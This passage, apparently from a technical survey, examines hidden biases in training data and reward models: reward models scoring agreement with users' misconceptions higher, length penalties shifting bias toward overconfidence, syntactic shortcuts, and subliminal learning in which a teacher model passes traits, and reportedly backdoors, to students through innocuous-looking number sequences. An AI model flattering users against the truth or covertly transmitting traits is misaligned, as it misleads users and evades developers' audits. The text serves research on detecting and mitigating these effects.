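The problem persists in recent reward models. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compares scores for answers that accept a user's misconception with scores for answers that correct it. For a substantial share of prompts, public reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average. *One Bias After Another* (2026) uses only questions that a reward model judges correctly when the user makes no suggestion, then adds a right or wrong suggestion to see whether the judgment changes. It lists this bias among those still unsolved.

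Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, generated training data in which the user's opinion doesn't help predict the correct answer. They turned examples from 17 existing datasets into true or false claims, such as "'this movie is great' is positive sentiment". The user, an invented professor, agrees or disagrees with each claim, but the correct answer depends only on whether the claim is true. They removed claims that the model got wrong when no opinion was given, since it could not learn to favor the truth over the user's opinion if it couldn't identify the truth.

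They used this data to fine-tune the chatbot itself, not a reward model. On questions about politics and philosophy, which were not in the training data, Google's Flan-PaLM models repeated the user's opinion 4.7% to 10.0% less often. The larger models also learned to reject false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446 almost every time, even when the user endorsed them, but the smallest model, with 8 billion parameters, began to agree with every false sum. The benefit carried over to new kinds of prompt in models that could answer correctly. The study did not test whether it persists after further training against a reward model that gives higher scores to agreement.

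### Optimising against a repaired reward model

A repair can also move the problem to another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a reward model and subtracted points for every token in an answer. With the strongest penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, but the chatbot's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. A likely reason is that hedging takes up words, and reward models already favour confident answers. The penalty was applied during training, but a dataset repaired for length alone could have the same effect.

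A preference for brevity might also encourage sycophancy. In 14,375 answers by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, the length penalty did not measurably increase sycophancy in the training experiment.

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score on a fixed set of answers can distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias to another feature. Their proof uses four chatbots that behave differently before optimisation. The reward model, the repair and every test score are the same for all four, but optimisation improves some and harms others. A high score on RewardBench is therefore weak evidence that a repair will work in practice.

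Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published remedies and found that five lowered answer quality in at least one setting. Another twelve improved the optimised chatbot, but their developers had not checked whether unrelated biases grew. The developers of the rest had not measured the effect on answer quality after optimisation. Lamparth and colleagues recommend optimising at least two different chatbots against a repaired reward model and tracking at least the length, confidence and sycophancy of their answers.

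## Biases that people do not recognise

A developer who balances preference data by length will not correct a bias toward jargon unless someone has thought to look for it. Du and colleagues make a general objection to refining datasets on these grounds. They argue that refinement removes only a limited number of recognised biases, and that the refined data may still contain statistical regularities that people find hard to identify.

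This objection does not hold for all refinement. Du and colleagues count adversarial filtering among the refinement methods, and filters such as AFLite delete easy examples without any list of the cues that make them easy. The objection also covers three different problems. Some patterns are obvious to any reader who looks for them, but nobody has listed them. All annotators share some habits, so the data contains few examples that break them. Some data changes a model through signals that a reader cannot see.

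### Visible patterns that nobody has listed

People can overlook biases in sentence structure. In the experiment by Shaib and colleagues, models learned to link each type of fact with a fixed sequence of parts of speech. Facts about countries, for instance, had the phrase "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" between the subject and the object. Nothing in this phrase suggests geography, and other words can fill the same sequence, so searching for suspicious words would not reveal the pattern.

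Paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed the grammar lowered the 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 93% to 53% and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 94% to 84%. When random words filled the familiar sequence, accuracy fell to between 13% and 24%. The models evidently used the grammar as a cue only when the sentence resembled normal English.

The researchers also designed a test for finished models. It combines each question with many prompt templates from a public training collection. Templates that the model answers correctly with count as familiar, and the rest count as unfamiliar. The test then replaces words in the templates with synonyms and compares the model's scores for the two groups. On Sentiment140, a dataset of short messages, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with familiar templates and 0.36 with unfamiliar ones.

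Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o result speculative because they do not know whether the model trained on these templates. The sorting also creates some of the gap, since a template that has already failed will probably fail again after a few words are swapped for synonyms, whatever the reason. The same applies to OLMo-2-7B's drop on this dataset. The experiment with the planted correlation is better evidence.

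Once someone has identified such a pattern, all the data-side methods can address it. A z-filter can replace every word with its part of speech and count the resulting sequences. Dataset designers can instruct writers to vary their sentence forms, and a generator can rewrite each prompt in several structures. Shaib and colleagues recommend varied syntax within each subject area, though they did not test whether this removes the shortcut. Before anyone has identified the pattern, the best hope is a filter based on a trained classifier, because the classifier may have learned the pattern.

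### Patterns in a handful of examples

A pattern can also escape notice because it is rare. If a dataset has three labels and a word always occurs with the same one, the word's z-statistic after n uses is √(2n). The word must occur 13 times to pass the threshold of 5 that Gardner and colleagues used for SNLI. After three uses, its z-statistic is only 2.4.

Image classifiers can learn a spurious pattern from very few examples. Yang, Chou and Chaudhuri (2022), in *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks*, added a pattern, such as a small square in a corner or noise over the whole picture, to a few training images of one class. They then added the same pattern to test images and counted how often the predicted probability of that class rose by more than 10 percentage points. With the strongest noise pattern, one to three altered images among 50,000 or more had a clear effect.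 Accuracy on unaltered test images hardly changed, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem.

Results with real photos were less consistent. The researchers arranged the training set so that a setting such as autumn appeared with only one kind of object. In five of nine trials, ten such photos were enough to make the network assign significantly more pictures of other things in that setting to that object's class. Yang and colleagues also describe an earlier case in which a face classifier was trained on a photo of Tony Blair against a pink background and then gave a higher probability of "Tony Blair" to any picture with a pink background.

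The team tried two data deletion methods, which are meant to undo the effect of particular examples on a trained network, and neither was effective. Filtering before training could still work, because the network would never be trained on the altered images, but someone would have to find one to three images among tens of thousands. Anyone who finds them after training may have to train the network again.

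It is uncertain how much of this applies to language, because Yang and colleagues tested only images. The patterns that changed an image most were much easier to learn than small ones, and one odd word in a long paragraph may be more like a small pattern.

### Habits that all annotators share

In SNLI, the phrase "nobody is" appears only in contradictions. A simple count reveals patterns like this, so the main difficulty is fixing them. A filter cannot add the missing examples of the phrase with other labels.

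Changing the writing task works better, as Bowman and colleagues' premise-editing protocol did for negation. A language model can also generate the missing combinations if a developer asks for them. Otherwise, it may reproduce the patterns in human writing, as GPT-4 did when it wrote hypotheses for SNLI's premises.

A shared habit is harder to recognise when it is an omission. If every writer asks about duration with "how long", counting the words in their questions will not show which other wordings are missing. Someone has to compare the dataset with a source that does not have the same gap.

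### Signals that readers cannot see

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that seems to have nothing to do with it. This is not strictly a shortcut, because the second model does not use a feature to predict a label. But it is the clearest evidence that training data can change a model in ways that reading the data would not reveal. The procedure has five steps:

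1. Tell a "teacher" model in its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, that it loves owls.
2. Have it continue thousands of short number sequences.
3. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format.
4. Fine-tune a "student", which starts from the same base model, on the remaining sequences. Leave out the owl prompt.
5. Ask the student to name its favourite animal.

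Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, repeated this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and a teacher with a preference for cats. They trained two students on the same 25,800 sequences. One student had all its weights adjusted, and it named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time. The figure was 87% for the other student, which was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method freezes the model and trains a small add-on whose size depends on a number called the rank, here set to 1, the smallest possible.

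Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires the teacher and student to share a base model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that the effect is most consistent when both derive from the same model, and Feng and colleagues found only weak transfer between different models. One explanation is that the prompt changes the teacher's choice of number at a few points in each sequence. A student with the same starting weights can presumably match those choices through the same internal change that makes the teacher favour owls. In a different model, the same numbers may have no connection with owls.

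Subliminal learning varies a lot between models and traits. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen only for preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it for more animals by varying the LoRA rank, but found no effect in Llama 3.1. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) reports meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in one of four models, and none for the more complex belief that AI is superior to humans. Dubiński and colleagues (2026) have since reported that learned capabilities and backdoors can transfer.

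The effect also depends on the system prompt. Nief and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen students on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers under one prompt and tested them under others. The Qwen and ChatGPT prompts tell the model that it is Qwen or ChatGPT. The table shows how often the answers contained "wolf" with a rank of 32:

| Prompt during fine-tuning | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with empty prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
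|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| Empty | 2.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |
| ChatGPT | 0.7% | 13.0% | 95.7% |

A developer who tested the third student with the Qwen prompt would conclude that it had no preference for wolves. Direct questions can also miss a trait in other ways. Feng and colleagues report that many students answered "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mentioned their teacher's animal when answering everyday questions.

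Nief and colleagues found that transfer was weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights, so they concluded that the effect was an artifact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues dispute this because the comparison used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) for every rank, and low ranks need a higher one. When they tuned the rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks had the strongest transfer. With 500,000 sequences, students acquired the preference at every rank tested, and also when all their weights were trained. Their figures use the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer in each setting, so they show what can happen more than what would happen in a typical training run.

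More data from the same teacher therefore makes this problem worse. Repeating 10,000 sequences up to 40 times did not have the same effect as adding new ones, at least at higher ranks. Penalties on large weights also strengthened the transfer, whereas Yang and colleagues found that they weakened the unwanted correlation for rare image patterns. The distribution of the signal may explain the difference. A penalty discourages a model from making a special adjustment for three odd images, but learning a faint tendency that runs through thousands of sequences may be the simplest way to fit them all.

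In phantom transfer, a variant by Draganov and colleagues, the teacher has a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, and answers ordinary instructions. A filter removes answers that mention the target of the preference, and a language model that knows the target looks for subtler signs. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquire the preference, even when their base model differs from the teacher's. Later investigations found that people and language models could often identify the preference by reading those answers, so the signal seems to be a visible pattern that the filter missed rather than an invisible one.

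Filtering by reading does not help with the number sequences, because they contain nothing a reader could notice. Nief and colleagues cite earlier work in which the effect disappeared when training excluded the positions where the teacher and student would predict different numbers. This kind of filter requires access to both models. Instructions for human annotators are irrelevant, since no person writes the data. A developer can choose a generator with a different base model from the student's, which should weaken the effect in number sequences but may not in ordinary text.

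Another approach is to examine what the data would do to a model. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) gave the teacher its trait with a steering vector, a set of numbers added to its internal activity. The gradients of the resulting data, which describe how training on it would change a model, correlated with that vector. They consider this promising for auditing data. It would probably work best for traits that an auditor already suspects, because the auditor needs a vector to compare the gradients with.

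### Comparing important words across datasets

Several tools try to find visible shortcuts before anyone has listed them. The method in *Identifying and Mitigating Spurious Correlations for Improving Robustness in NLP Models* (Wang, Sridhar and colleagues, 2021) starts with the words to which a trained BERT classifier gives the most attention. It then looks for words that matter much more in one dataset than in another. "Good" should matter in both film and restaurant reviews, whereas "Spielberg" should matter only in film reviews. Some legitimate words, such as "delicious", are also specific to one subject, so the last step replaces each candidate with synonyms and keeps those for which accuracy changes.

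Crowd workers judged whether each of the top 50 words really determined the sentiment. The table shows the share that did not, which the researchers count as true shortcuts:

| Reviews | Important words | After comparing datasets | After trying synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films (SST-2) | 2% | 4% | 32% |
| Yelp | 18% | 30% | 56% |
| Kitchen products (Amazon) | 78% | 100% | 100% |

The method worked well on kitchen reviews, where it mostly found brand names and utensils, but two-thirds of its candidates in film reviews were wrong. These figures don't measure how many shortcuts it missed. To test this, the researchers used short biographies of surgeons and physicians, in which 12 gendered words were the known shortcuts. The method's top 50 words included nine of them. The test was fairly easy because the dataset's makers had removed most female surgeons and male physicians to make gender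 a strong cue.

Hiding the confirmed shortcut words during training had little effect on accuracy on new kinds of review. Accuracy rose from 71.5% to 72.8% for a model trained on kitchen reviews and tested on film reviews, and fell from 84.3% to 84.1% for one trained on film reviews and tested on electronics reviews. In the biographies, the gap in accuracy between men and women shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9, mainly because accuracy for women fell from 99.5% to 92.4%. Some loss was to be expected, since gender had been helping the model.

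The approach needs a second dataset for the same task in which the shortcut is absent. Ravuru and Srivastava object that such a dataset is rarely available when biases come from a shared annotation procedure. For example, SNLI and MNLI writers had the same task and used negation in the same way, so a negation word that matters in both datasets would look like a legitimate cue. Wang and colleagues also looked mostly at single words, so their method would miss a grammatical pattern.

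### Searching by eye

*ShortcutLens* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) lets users decide which patterns are shortcuts. The program lists patterns of one or two words, in which each position is either a specific word or any word of a given part of speech. For each pattern, it shows how many examples match and how many of those have the same label. Users can then read the matching examples and see how accurate existing models are with and without them.

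One case study examined a Chinese test of spatial reasoning, in which models must recognise sentences whose location words no longer make sense. Nine models averaged 69% accuracy, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common label. A search found five patterns that each had at least 100 matches, with at least 75% of those matches sharing a label. One was a noun followed by "left", which had 143 matches, 87% with the same label. Another was a number next to the word "in", which has no obvious connection with the task. The person running the search read the matching test examples and found that they were all variants of one source sentence, and that most of these variants had the same label.

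A statistical filter could have deleted those sentences, but it would not have revealed the cause. The user concluded that future versions should balance the labels across variants of the same sentence, which would also prevent similar artifacts with other words. In the second case study, on grammatical acceptability, sentences with patterns like "The men will" were nearly always acceptable. The user proposed writing unacceptable sentences with these patterns by deleting an essential word, as in "The men will all".

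The two users in these studies were co-authors who had helped design the program, so it is unclear how much other people would find. The program also cannot represent patterns of more than two words. Jin and colleagues measure how well a pattern predicts the label, which does not prove that a model uses the pattern.

### Patterns proposed by a language model

*UNMASK*, the pipeline that Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates the search and adds a check for whether a classifier relies on the patterns found. A language model receives batches of training examples without their labels and generates candidate surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any example. One such line might check whether the hypothesis contains "never". The pipeline runs each line on the sampled examples to test whether the pattern predicts a label, then repeats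 the test on held-out examples. The check for reliance comes only after both tests and uses label-preserving edits.

On MNLI, the ten final patterns included negation, hypothesis length and three kinds of word overlap. Researchers had reported these artifacts years earlier, and the language model's training data may have included those reports, so rediscovering the artifacts is weak evidence that the pipeline can find unknown ones.

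On CivilComments, the toxicity dataset, the pipeline found patterns for six of the eight annotated identities but missed "male" and "female", which most people would have listed. Ravuru and Srivastava used its patterns to define balanced groups and retrained BERT's last layer on them, which raised worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%. With groups based on a list of single words, it reached 64.8%, or 68.2% if the words had first passed the pipeline's statistical tests. With product-of-experts training, however, the word list did better than the pipeline's patterns (69.3% against 66.0%).

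On film reviews, the pipeline flagged strong sentiment words as predictive but detected no reliance by BERT on those it could test. BERT presumably does use such words, but each edit had to preserve the sentiment, so it would replace a positive word with another positive expression and leave the prediction unchanged. The check therefore correctly avoids counting cues that are part of the task as shortcuts.

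Ravuru and Srivastava say that the pipeline cannot detect topic, style or other features that cannot be written as a true-or-false expression. In one part of RewardBench 2, a set of preference data, none of 95 suggestions passed the tests, and Ravuru and Srivastava could not tell whether the data was clean or the code could not express its biases. The pipeline can also miss rare patterns, because the language model receives only 5,000 examples. A pattern that occurs in 100 of MNLI's 393,000 training pairs would appear about once in a random sample of that size.

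The pipeline can miss a habit that annotators share if they follow it too consistently. Before making any edits, the pipeline checks whether the classifier wrongly predicts the label associated with a pattern for examples that have the pattern but a different correct label. SNLI has no such examples for "nobody is", so the check would have nothing to test.

### Filters that act without naming the bias

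AFLite and similar filters seem to work without people having to identify the biases first. Results on SNLI's ambiguous examples and on Le Bras and colleagues' artificial data give some support to the claim that such filters also weaken cues nobody has listed.

Researchers can confirm a filter's success only for biases they know how to measure. Filtering made negation, word overlap and label-specific words less of a problem, and it is reasonable to expect the same for some unlisted cues that are equally common and easy to learn. A stronger test would be to plant an unusual pattern in real text, as Shaib and colleagues did with grammar, and have someone unaware of it choose and run the filter.

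This expectation is weaker for the other biases in this section. A pattern that occurs in only one example cannot make that example easier to predict, because the classifier has never seen the pattern elsewhere. If a habit has almost no exceptions, the filter deletes most uses of the phrase involved and leaves the model little to learn from. A list of numbers from a teacher model with a bias towards owls has no label that a simple classifier could guess too easily.

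Nobody can fully check what a filter that removes predictable examples has deleted, because a predictability score does not show why an example was easy. Jin and colleagues warn that automatic methods may delete simple but representative examples and still leave irrelevant patterns in the data. Developers can compare word statistics before and after filtering, or run a discovery tool on the deleted examples, but each method reveals only the kinds of pattern it can express.

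A model that selects data can even introduce a bias. In logit-linear selection, a method that Feng and colleagues also tested, the examples come from an existing preference dataset and a model only decides which ones to keep. It scores each pair of answers twice, with and without a system prompt that says it loves owls:

w = [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)] with the prompt − [log p(chosen) − log p(rejected)] without it

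A positive w means the prompt makes the model favour the chosen answer more strongly. In some settings, student models trained on the pairs with the highest scores began to mention owls more often, although the model had written none of the data. The researchers chose the prompt to produce this effect and did not test whether a filter with an unnoticed preference would pass that preference on in the same way.
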